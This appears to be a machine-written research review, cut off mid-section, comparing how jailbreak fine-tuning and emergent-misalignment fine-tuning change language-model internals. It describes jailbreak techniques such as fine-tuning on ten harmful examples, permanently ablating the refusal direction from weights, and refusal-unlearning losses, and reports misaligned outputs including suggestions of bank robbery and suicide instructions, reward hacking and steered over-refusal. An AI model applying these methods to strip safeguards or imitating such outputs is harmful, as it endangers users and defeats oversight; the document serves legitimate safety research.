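# Comparing the internal changes caused by jailbreak fine-tuning and by emergent-misalignment fine-tuning

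## Two kinds of fine-tuning and the question about their internals

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a comparatively small set of example conversations. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the model imitates the examples. Companies fine-tune to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, and their customers often fine-tune the assistant again for a narrower job.

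That later round can make the assistant's behavior worse in two ways. The model may start to comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, or it may give malicious answers to ordinary questions. These failures look quite different from outside, but nobody yet knows how far they involve the same changes inside the model. Anyone who hopes to detect or repair both with one tool would need to find out.

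### What the two kinds of fine-tuning do

A model trained only to predict internet text is not especially helpful or harmless. Developers therefore add safety training, in which they train the model on examples of good answers and then reward it for answers that human raters prefer. One result is refusal, in which the model responds with an apology and a statement that it cannot help. In this report, "starting model" means the chat model after safety training and before the fine-tuning under study. Many papers call it the "base" model, which is confusing because "base" can also mean a model with no chat training.

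Jailbreak fine-tuning removes a model's refusals of harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that ten adversarial examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. They also found that harmless, widely used instruction datasets eroded refusal, though to a lesser extent. In a mild example from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the chat model Llama-3 8B Instruct declined to write a news story falsely accusing an American president of heroin addiction. After jailbreak fine-tuning, a model would typically write it.

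The other failure is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code and got a model that gave malicious responses on topics unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on bad advice in several fields. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, a model fine-tuned only on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, although the user had not asked for anything illegal.

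Such answers are usually a minority. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, quotes Betley and colleagues' rates as 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. In Betley and colleagues' most informative control, the vulnerable code was the same but the request said it was for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The effect therefore depends on the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

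In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, yongzx points out that researchers test for the two failures with different prompts. In jailbreak studies, they ask harmful questions and count refusals, while in emergent-misalignment studies they ask innocent questions and look for malice. The two kinds of model also behave differently on the same tests. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark that scores eight misaligned behaviours and tracks refusal separately as a possible confounder.

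### Activations, directions and latents

A language model of this kind is a transformer, a stack of layers that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{(what layer } l \text{ adds)}$$

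An activation is the set of values at a given layer and token. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model Nadaf studied, has 48 layers, and each activation has 5,120 numbers.

A direction is a line through that 5,120-dimensional space along which some concept or behaviour varies. The usual recipe is a subtraction of averages. Arditi and colleagues ran their models on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, averaged the activations in each group, and took the difference:

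$$r = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmless})$$

They called the best such vector the refusal direction. Misalignment needs a different contrast because the prompts are all innocent. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, subtract the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned answers to the same 50 prompts. They warn that the resulting direction may also encode differences in content or style. Nadaf keeps the answer text fixed and changes only the description of the speaker, which is reckless in one pass and cautious in the other. These differences in method make it hard to compare directions across papers. A refusal direction and a misalignment direction could point different ways simply because the first comes from differences between requests and the second from differences between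 answers or speakers.

Directions of this sort need a researcher who already knows what to contrast. Sparse autoencoders do not. Models seem to pack more concepts into an activation than it has dimensions, a situation that *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes under the name superposition, so single numbers in the list rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry is a latent. It has an activation strength $f_i$, which is zero most of the time, and a fixed decoder direction $d_i$. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), simplified a little, the reconstruction is

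$$\hat{x} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m + b$$

where $b$ is a constant offset and $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions.

A toy case shows what this buys. Suppose activations have only three numbers, the offset is zero, and the dictionary has five latents, with these decoder directions and invented meanings:

- $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, a request for advice
- $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, medicine
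- $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$, an apology
- $d_4 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, sarcastic bad advice
- $d_5 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, money

The starting model reads a question about money and produces the activation $(1, 3, 4)$. One could build that vector from $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, but two latents are enough:

$$(1, 3, 4) = 1 \cdot d_1 + 5 \cdot d_5$$

This is a request for advice about money, with no medicine and no apology in it. Now suppose that after fine-tuning the same question produces $(4, 7, 4)$. Two of the three raw numbers have moved, which tells us little. The decomposition is more informative:

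$$(4, 7, 4) = 1 \cdot d_1 + 5 \cdot d_4 + 5 \cdot d_5$$

The request and the topic are unchanged, but the "sarcastic bad advice" latent has gone from 0 to 5. Comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning is called model diffing. Wang and colleagues did this on GPT-4o with a dictionary of 2.1 million latents. Real latents come without labels, so researchers have to infer each one's meaning from the texts on which it is most active, and the inference can be wrong.

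### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts some property, such as whether the user's request is harmful. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activation contains that information, but the model may not use it.

The other tools interfere with the model while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the chat model Gemma 7B, it refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

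Ablation takes something out. With a direction $\hat{r}$ of length one, the operation is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

which leaves the activation with no component along $\hat{r}$. Researchers can also set a single latent to zero, and the two are not equivalent. In the toy case, zeroing the bad-advice latent turns $(4, 7, 4)$ back into $(1, 3, 4)$. Ablating the direction $d_4$ removes 8 units along it where the latent had contributed 5, because $d_1$ and $d_5$ also point partly that way, so some of the request and some of the topic go too.

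Patching replaces an activation in one model with the corresponding activation from another to test whether a particular component carries a difference between them. Haseeb and Tahir applied it to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, they replaced the outputs of five heads with those from the model before fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9%.

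### Three possible answers

Both kinds of fine-tuning may weaken the same safety mechanism. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues something similar about emergent misalignment, that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the earlier alignment training and older behaviour returns. He compared three versions of a Qwen coding model and found that the insecure-code version and the version with no alignment training assigned a harmful answer about the same probability, much higher than the aligned version did. He also reports a direction in activation space that both insecure code and misaligned answers activate. Extending this explanation to jailbreak fine-tuning is an inference, but a natural one, because the loss of refusals also looks like erosion of alignment training.

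Helpful-only models, which developers post-train without refusal examples so that they answer nearly everything, are a problem for the idea that both kinds of fine-tuning erode a common safety mechanism. Wang and colleagues scored a helpful-only GPT-4o at 7% on their misalignment measure, with the bad answers confined to a few narrow areas, so a lack of refusal is not enough to cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made the model about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version after the same fine-tuning, so emergent misalignment does not require eroding refusal. A defender of the common mechanism can still reply that it is broader than refusal and that helpful-only models have most of it.

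Another view is that the mechanisms are separate, with jailbreak fine-tuning opening a refusal gate and emergent-misalignment fine-tuning changing the model's persona. The idea of a gate comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), who conclude in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that safety training adds a refusal gate but leaves the abilities behind it in place. They localised refusal to a short run of consecutive layers. However, the gate need not be a single latent. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a core of latents shared by many types of refusal, along with more specialised latents.

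Wang and colleagues' own explanation is the persona picture, in which a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, some of them unpleasant. Training on narrowly bad answers strengthens an unpleasant character because doing so makes those answers more likely, and the model then shows the character's other behaviour too. Nadaf provides some support for this idea. Nadaf extracted a persona subspace (a small set of directions) from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, and removing it throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to none. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may simply have prevented the model from learning from the fine-tuning data. The evidence also comes from only one model.

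The remaining possibility is that the internal changes partly overlap, and there are hints that they do. The latent that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", is also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character. This evidence is only suggestive because it concerns prompts rather than fine-tuning. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by the same group at OpenAI, found that fine-tuning on bad advice lowers the activation of a set of latents related to explaining and giving advice. Jailbreak fine-tuning could plausibly lower some of those as well.

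| Account | After jailbreak fine-tuning | After emergent-misalignment fine-tuning | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common mechanism | Safety-related latents fall | The same latents fall | The same layers change in both models |
| Gate and persona | Refusal latents fall on harmful requests; persona latents barely move | Persona latents rise on harmless questions; refusal latents barely move | Refusal changes sit in a short run of layers; persona changes can sit elsewhere |
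| Partial overlap | Refusal latents fall, and some assistant or persona latents move | Persona latents rise, and some of those same latents move | Some layers change in both, others in only one |

The layer predictions are weaker because two unrelated mechanisms can occupy the same layer. Partial overlap is also too easy to confirm, since almost any two rounds of fine-tuning will have some change in common. A fair test needs a control model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data, and should count only the shared changes that are absent from the control. However, the control may itself have lost some of its refusals, given what Qi and colleagues found about harmless datasets.

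Models that have had the same kind of fine-tuning may also differ internally. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found different internals in jailbroken models that complied with harmful requests at nearly the same high rate. Imitating harmful answers caused broad, distributed drift, while reinforcement learning left the model's representation of safety mostly intact. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the persona account outright. It reports no general misalignment direction that transfers between models, and treats the effect as generalisation that depends on the dataset. If this is right, how much the two failures overlap may depend on which pair of datasets is compared.

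### What changes, and what causes the behaviour

This evidence bears on whether the same latents, directions or layers change in both kinds of model, and whether the changed parts cause the behaviour. Finding the same changes in both is only weak evidence that they cause the behaviour, because fine-tuning also changes many things that don't affect the harmful or misaligned answers.

Wang and colleagues addressed the questions in separate steps. They first ranked latents by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning and took 1,000 candidates. They then steered with each candidate to see which could make the original model misaligned and realign the misaligned models, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

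Reversing an internal change can correct misalignment even when the change itself does little to cause it. OpenAI found that raising some of the latents that fine-tuning had lowered restored good behaviour in the misaligned models, but lowering many of the most effective ones in the original model did little harm. If jailbreak fine-tuning also lowered one of these latents, the two kinds of fine-tuning would share an internal change, but this would not show that the two failures have a common cause.

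Most of the available evidence comes from studies that examine only jailbroken models or only emergently misaligned ones. No known study runs the same internal comparison on both kinds of model, fine-tuned from the same starting model.

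## How the two kinds of model behave differently

Betley and colleagues compared the behavior of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code with that of a jailbroken version. According to yongzx, 98% of the jailbroken model's training data was benign completions, and in the other 2% the assistant complied with a harmful request, such as one asking how to extract poison from a nightshade plant.

### Harmful requests and harmless questions

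The insecure-code model was more likely than the jailbroken model to refuse harmful requests, but it was less safe overall. The other tests included innocent free-form questions, factual questions that check whether a model will lie, and Machiavelli, a benchmark that measures whether a model will act unethically to earn rewards. yongzx reports the direction of these differences but not their size.

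The insecure-code model did not comply with harmful requests as readily as the control did, which suggests that insecure code does not simply jailbreak a model.

However, the control contained very few harmful examples, and emergent misalignment depends heavily on the share of bad data. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in a training set of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, but code required 75%. They also found that a misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers after training on about 120 samples of secure code. A model whose data is 98% benign might therefore stay well-behaved on innocent questions whatever the other 2% contains. A fairer control would have the same proportion of harmful examples as the insecure-code set.

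Betley and colleagues' control also represents only one way to jailbreak a model. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares three: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the ablation of refusal features. All three brought models close to the maximum harmfulness score on two standard sets of harmful requests, but their side effects differed. On a Qwen model, reinforcement learning left general ability close to the starting model's, whereas supervised fine-tuning made the model more compliant but less capable.

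### Models that never learned to refuse

Helpful-only models are a stronger test, because their post-training rewards them for answering every query. Wang and colleagues gave the helpful-only GPT-4o a misalignment evaluation of 44 prompts, including "hey I feel bored" and "What are your political beliefs?". An answer counts as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical acts, so a wish for more power is not enough by itself.

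In about half of the answers behind its 7% score, the model responded to someone with an everyday problem by recommending suicide and giving detailed instructions. Most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. Training had taught the model to supply cruel insults and self-harm instructions on request, and it had started to give them without being asked. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a case of misalignment generalising from the helpful-only training itself. Compliance training can therefore produce some malicious answers to harmless prompts, though here they closely resembled what the model had learned to supply.

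Further fine-tuning this model on benign human-written data or on examples of reward hacking (cheating on the tests that grade a task) raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original level, but the bad answers were still mostly of the same few kinds. Anyone who looked only at the total score could easily mistake this increase for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice or vulnerable code produced the broad pattern of bad answers that the safety-trained GPT-4o showed after the same fine-tuning.

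Safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became in supervised fine-tuning, which is evidence against loss of refusal as the cause of the misalignment. In reinforcement learning, however, Wang and colleagues found that safety training did matter. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and a helpful-only version of it, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law or car maintenance. The helpful-only model became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it generates itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies the answers. If a model rarely produces malicious answers, there are few for the grader to reward.

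Safety training may therefore offer some protection against emergent misalignment when the model has to find the bad answers itself, but it isn't clear that refusal is the reason. The helpful-only o3-mini was trained without any safety data, so it may have lacked other good behaviors too, and it still refused in some domains.

Reasoning models rewarded for bad advice more often mentioned alternative personas in their written reasoning, including "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" and "DAN" (short for Do Anything Now), a character from a well-known jailbreak prompt. This is a more direct hint that jailbreaking and emergent misalignment can draw on the same personas, although the personas a model names in its reasoning may not be what drives its answers.

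### Removing refusal in one domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tried to remove refusals on one topic and leave the rest alone. They collected a model's own refusals on that topic and trained the model to make them less likely. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a refusal $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the starting model. Their loss, rearranged, is the average over these refusals of

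$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start $\rho = 1$. As the refusal becomes less likely, $\rho$ and the loss both fall towards zero, and the pressure on the model fades. Nothing in the formula specifies what the model should say instead. The method therefore removes refusals without showing the model any harmful answers, which is useful for telling the effect of losing refusal from the effect of imitating bad behaviour.

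They ran the procedure twice on Mistral 7B, once for cybersecurity and once for physical safety. The scores below are percentages, and higher means safer.

| Domain tested | Starting model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Physical-safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Physical safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
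| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 |

Removing refusals about physical safety affected nearly every category, and the cybersecurity score fell almost as far as it did when cybersecurity was the target. The effect spread similarly in Qwen2.5 7B, where the cybersecurity score fell from 93 to 13 and the bias score from 100 to 62. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers also affected other categories in this way, so the spread doesn't depend on the unusual loss.

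Most of what Mushtaq and colleagues call emergent misalignment is a jailbreak that spread further than intended. Five of the seven scores count how often the model refuses or deflects. A fall in those scores shows that refusals in different domains depend on something in common, as expected from Arditi and colleagues' single refusal direction. It is not evidence of malice towards a user who asked for nothing harmful.

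For the bias and toxicity scores, by contrast, the judge decided whether the answer itself was biased or toxic. In one bias question, a Muslim person and a Jewish person flee shortly before a bomb explodes, and the model has to say who probably planted it. Mistral's rate of biased answers to such questions rose from 3.5% to 60.5%. This is bad behaviour in its own right. But the correct answer is that nobody can tell, which is a way of declining to answer, and a model trained not to decline may pick someone instead. None of the tests measured whether the model would offer something harmful unprompted, for instance to a bored user.

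A failed attempt to make Qwen comply also shows that refusal counts can be misleading. Mushtaq and colleagues first fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they asked the model whether to put a fork in a wall socket, it produced a web server's "403 Forbidden" error page. When they asked about stepping in front of a truck, it wrote a few lines of code that called a function for avoiding dangerous situations. Training had made the usual wording of a refusal unlikely, and the model refused in code instead. They then had to train all of the weights to get it to comply.

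The spread to other domains was partly avoidable. Adding refusal examples from those domains to the physical-safety unlearning brought Mistral's cybersecurity score back up to 69.5, but its bias score only reached 56.5.

They also looked for an explanation in the starting model's activations. They recorded activations at the last token of 200 prompts per domain, using layer 5 because earlier work had placed the decision to refuse in the early-middle layers. From these they extracted a main direction of variation for cybersecurity and another for physical safety. They measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations on other domains' prompts (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular). In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to activations on physical-safety prompts, and the physical-safety direction overlapped with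 activations from every other domain. These similarities roughly match the domains where refusals fell.

I would not rely much on that match, because it is based on two interventions and the toxicity score hardly changed despite the overlap. The directions also come from prompts on particular topics, so they may represent those topics rather than anything related to refusal.

### Refusal and misaligned behaviour across eight models

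For a wider view of what bad-answer fine-tuning does to refusal, the best source is EMERGE, the benchmark from Domingues and colleagues. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight behaviours before and after. The behaviours are hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, dangerous content, abusive content, anti-human sentiment, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour in the starting model and $r'$ the rate after fine-tuning, the shift is

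$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. The figures below are averages over the datasets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in dangerous content | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | −6.3 |
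| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

The two Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often after fine-tuning but still became clearly more misaligned, so emergent misalignment does not require a fall in the overall refusal rate. However, the three models with the largest shifts also had the largest drops in refusals. The rank correlation between average shift and loss of refusals is about 0.6, which is weak evidence with only eight models.

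The refusal column also gives only one average per model, which can hide larger changes on particular kinds of prompt. The dangerous-content test uses requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which jailbreak researchers also use. Ministral produced dangerous content on about 10% of these requests before fine-tuning on bad answers and about 68% afterwards, so for that model the training was also a fairly effective jailbreak. Models trained on matched good answers produced slightly less dangerous content on average than before, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase.

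Domingues and colleagues then asked how far the eight behaviours move together. They treated each model and dataset pair as a point with eight coordinates, one per behaviour, and calculated the correlations between the coordinates. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_8$ of the correlation matrix give the variance along each independent axis, and an effective number of dimensions is

$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_8)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_8^2}$$

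The eight behaviours had an effective dimensionality of 1.63, where 1 would mean they varied together perfectly and 8 would mean they were unrelated. Shuffling the behaviour labels raised this to 7.38. A single axis accounted for 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours increased along it. Most of the remaining variance came from deception and, to a lesser extent, weapons.

The common axis could largely reflect how strongly fine-tuning affected each model, rather than a single misalignment mechanism that includes compliance with harmful requests. Each dataset's average was subtracted first, so the remaining variation was between models. A model that fine-tuning changes a lot, like Ministral, will tend to shift on everything, and one that it barely changes, like Qwen3.8-27B, will shift on nothing.

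The results for individual datasets suggest a looser connection between compliance and the other behaviours, and its strength seems to depend on the training data. On the six datasets of incorrect advice about cars, careers, education, finance, law and science, a model's shift in anti-human sentiment closely tracked its average shift, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 1.00, while the correlations for dangerous content were only 0.36 to 0.57. On the datasets of bad medical answers, evil answers, hallucinations and slanted political opinions, the correlations for dangerous content were 0.88 or higher. Each correlation comes from only eight models, so the exact values are unreliable.

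Fine-tuning on insecure code had surprisingly little effect on these models. The average score across all eight models was 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight selected questions, although discrimination shifted by 0.18. The contrast they found between the two kinds of model in GPT-4o may therefore not carry over to open-weight models. EMERGE can't settle this, because none of its thirteen datasets is a jailbreak set.

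### Whether one internal change could produce both patterns

Two models can behave differently because the same internal change is stronger in one than in the other. Suppose both kinds of fine-tuning move a model a distance $s$ along the same direction, and the model stops refusing harmful requests once $s$ passes 1 and starts giving malicious answers to harmless questions once $s$ passes 3. A model at $s = 2$ would look purely jailbroken, while one at $s = 4$ would seem to have a different and worse problem, although it had only moved further in the same direction.

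Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive on other tests. Even so, its "toxic persona" latent was more active than in a control, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

However, the simple version of this explanation can't account for Betley and colleagues' comparison. It implies that a model at $s = 4$ should comply with harmful requests at least as often as one at $s = 2$, but the insecure-code model refused more often than the jailbroken one. Compliance might fall again at high values of $s$, perhaps because a malicious character is not especially obliging, but I know of no evidence for that.

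Differences in the training data offer a more plausible explanation. The jailbreak set contained harmful requests with compliant answers, while the insecure-code set consisted of ordinary coding tasks, so only the first trained compliance directly. Both datasets could produce a common internal change, and each could add another of its own. The changes would then partly overlap, but the models' answers alone would not show how large the common part was.

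## Refusal and misalignment as directions, and what probes read from them

Comparing directions in a model's activations is one way to measure how much the two internal changes have in common. If both kinds of fine-tuning work through the same mechanism, the direction that controls refusal should be closely related to the one that controls misalignment. Researchers have found directions that strongly affect each behaviour, though mostly in different models.

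### The refusal direction

To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between the model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and at several token positions after the user's instruction, where the model has read the whole request but hasn't started to answer. This gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. They then tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the vector that best prevented refusal when ablated and caused it when added, with little other effect on the model.

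This search therefore yields the candidate vector that best controls refusal. A plain difference of averages might only reflect how the two sets of instructions differ in topic.

The method worked on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token largely disabled refusal, while adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions.

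Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, they substituted

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

so that no part of the model could write along $\hat{r}$ again. This jailbreak needs no harmful answers and no training. On a standard set of harmful requests, it raised the success rate on Qwen 7B from 7% to 79%. On Llama-2 7B it reached only 23% with the model's default system prompt, although it reached 80% without one.

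We know exactly what this jailbreak changes inside the model. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can produce similar behaviour through quite different internal changes, so we can't infer how fine-tuning affected the refusal direction just from knowing that the direction exists.

### Several directions with a common core

Later work complicates the idea that refusal has a single direction. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others covered questions too incomplete to answer, requests for abilities the model lacks, and questions that treat the model as a person. On Gemma-2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

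Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless made the model refuse more prompts of every kind. The refusals differed mostly in wording. For instance, a direction taken from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while safety directions produced talk of harm and illegality. Some of the similarity comes from strong steering. At the strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 93% of benign prompts, which leaves little room for refusal rates to differ. Joad and colleagues do report a similar pattern at lower strengths, though some of the non-safety directions took effect slightly more gradually.

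Ablation distinguished the directions more clearly. On Gemma, removing the direction for any one category stopped at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed test set, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81%. The gap was smaller on the other two models. On Llama-3 8B, removing the best single-category direction stopped 39% of refusals, compared with 70% for the mixture direction. On Qwen 7B, the figures were 74% and 87%.

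An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests why: the directions seem to be different mixtures of overlapping latents. For each category, Joad and colleagues selected the ten latents whose firing rates differed most between refused and answered prompts. The latents that recurred across categories form a shared core. The selected latents could reconstruct most of the category directions with cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97. This analysis covers only Gemma and Llama, and uses activations from a single token just before the answer.

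A comparison with emergent misalignment therefore depends on which refusals were used to compute the refusal direction. A misalignment direction might resemble the core, only the part that concerns harm, or neither.

### What jailbreak fine-tuning does to refusal

A refusal direction can fail in at least two ways. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the starting model's average activation is $(4, 1)$ on harmful requests and $(0, 1)$ on harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference, $(4, 0)$.

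One jailbreak changes the harmful average to $(1, 1)$. The difference is now $(1, 0)$, which points the same way but is a quarter as long, so harmful requests activate the direction much more weakly. Another jailbreak changes the harmful average to $(1, 5)$, which makes the difference $(1, 4)$. This is about as long as the original but has turned by 76°. Both models have dropped from 4 to 1 along the old direction, so a researcher who measures only along that direction can't tell them apart. The researcher has to estimate the direction again in the fine-tuned model to detect the turn.

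Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, made both measurements. They described refusal with a small set of $k$ perpendicular directions, which form the columns of a matrix $B_0$ taken from the starting model. For an activation $h$ on a harmful prompt, they tracked

$$\text{magnitude} = \lVert B_0^{\top}h \rVert, \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{\lVert B_0^{\top}h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

(their formula for alignment is a cosine, which simplifies to this ratio). They then re-estimated the directions in the fine-tuned model as $B_t$ and computed

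$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t \rVert_*$$

where the last term sums the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces and divides by $k$. Drift is 0 if the subspace has stayed put and 1 if the new subspace is perpendicular to the old one. In the toy case, the first jailbreak has a drift of 0 and the second a drift of 0.76.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten synthetic harmful examples lowered alignment and magnitude, and raised drift and the success rate of harmful requests. The same happened with LoRA and with ReFT, which learns edits to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. So on this model, jailbreak fine-tuning both reduced activity in the old refusal subspace and moved the subspace. However, the falls in alignment and magnitude are not independent evidence, because the two measures differ only in whether they divide by the activation's length.

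Asif and Amiri used the result to design a defence. During fine-tuning, they penalised the part of each learned edit that lay inside the refusal subspace, and the resulting models complied with harmful requests about as rarely as they had before fine-tuning. This suggests that movement inside the subspace contributes to the loss of refusal. The evidence would be stronger if penalising a random subspace of the same size gave much less protection.

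In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of five code-capable models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. They added up the probabilities of 22 common ways to begin a refusal. On harmful requests, this total was between 0.52 and 0.92 before fine-tuning, depending on the model, and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterward.

They also estimated a harmfulness direction from 48 harmful and 48 benign requests, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rotated this direction by 72° on Llama-3.2-3B and by 54.4° on average. The average corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the two directions, which seems like a substantial reorganisation of how the model represents harm.

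The model's representation of harmful content may have changed much less than the measured angle suggests. In the starting model, harmful requests differ from benign ones both in their content and because the model is about to refuse them. After jailbreak fine-tuning, only the difference in content is left. If these two parts were perpendicular and the refusal part were 1.4 times as long as the content part, losing the refusal part would turn the measured direction by about 54°, even with the representation of harmful content unchanged. There is also no angle for a model fine-tuned on benign data, which would show how far the direction turns without jailbreak training.

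Tian and colleagues' probe results are consistent with this milder interpretation. On three of the models, they trained probes to distinguish harmful from benign requests and scored them by AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one. In the late layers, the AUC stayed above 0.97 after fine-tuning, although the models complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful requests. But they trained a new probe for each version of the model, and a new probe would also succeed on both jailbreaks in the toy case. The result therefore shows that the models still contain information about harm, but not that it lies along the old direction.

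Fine-tuning may therefore leave the representation of harm mostly intact while later layers stop using it. Joad and colleagues cite work that separates a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out refusal. This fits the gate account, in which a jailbreak opens the gate and changes little else.

A few of the findings on the same models are harder to interpret:

- After fine-tuning, the models fully refused 59% of a set of safe prompts, up from 4%. The prompts come from XSTest, which uses harmless questions to check for excessive refusal. A refusal mechanism that had simply gone quiet would not do this. One that now reacted to the wrong requests might, but the cause is unclear.
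- Between 44% and 55% of the neurons that Tian and colleagues had associated with harmful requests became less active. They treat this as suppression, but about half would fall if fine-tuning pushed each neuron up or down at random.
- A model can begin to refuse and then comply. After Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was fine-tuned on a set of malicious code, there were 32 harmful requests on which it put a probability of at least 0.9 on opening with a refusal. On 22 of them it went on to produce harmful content.

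The last of these matters because most of the studies measure refusal at the end of the prompt, where the model's activations could look nearly normal even though it is about to give a harmful answer.

### A direction for emergent misalignment

The best-known misalignment direction comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice until 18.8% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. At each of the 48 layers, they averaged the activations over all answer tokens, separately for misaligned and aligned answers, and took the difference.

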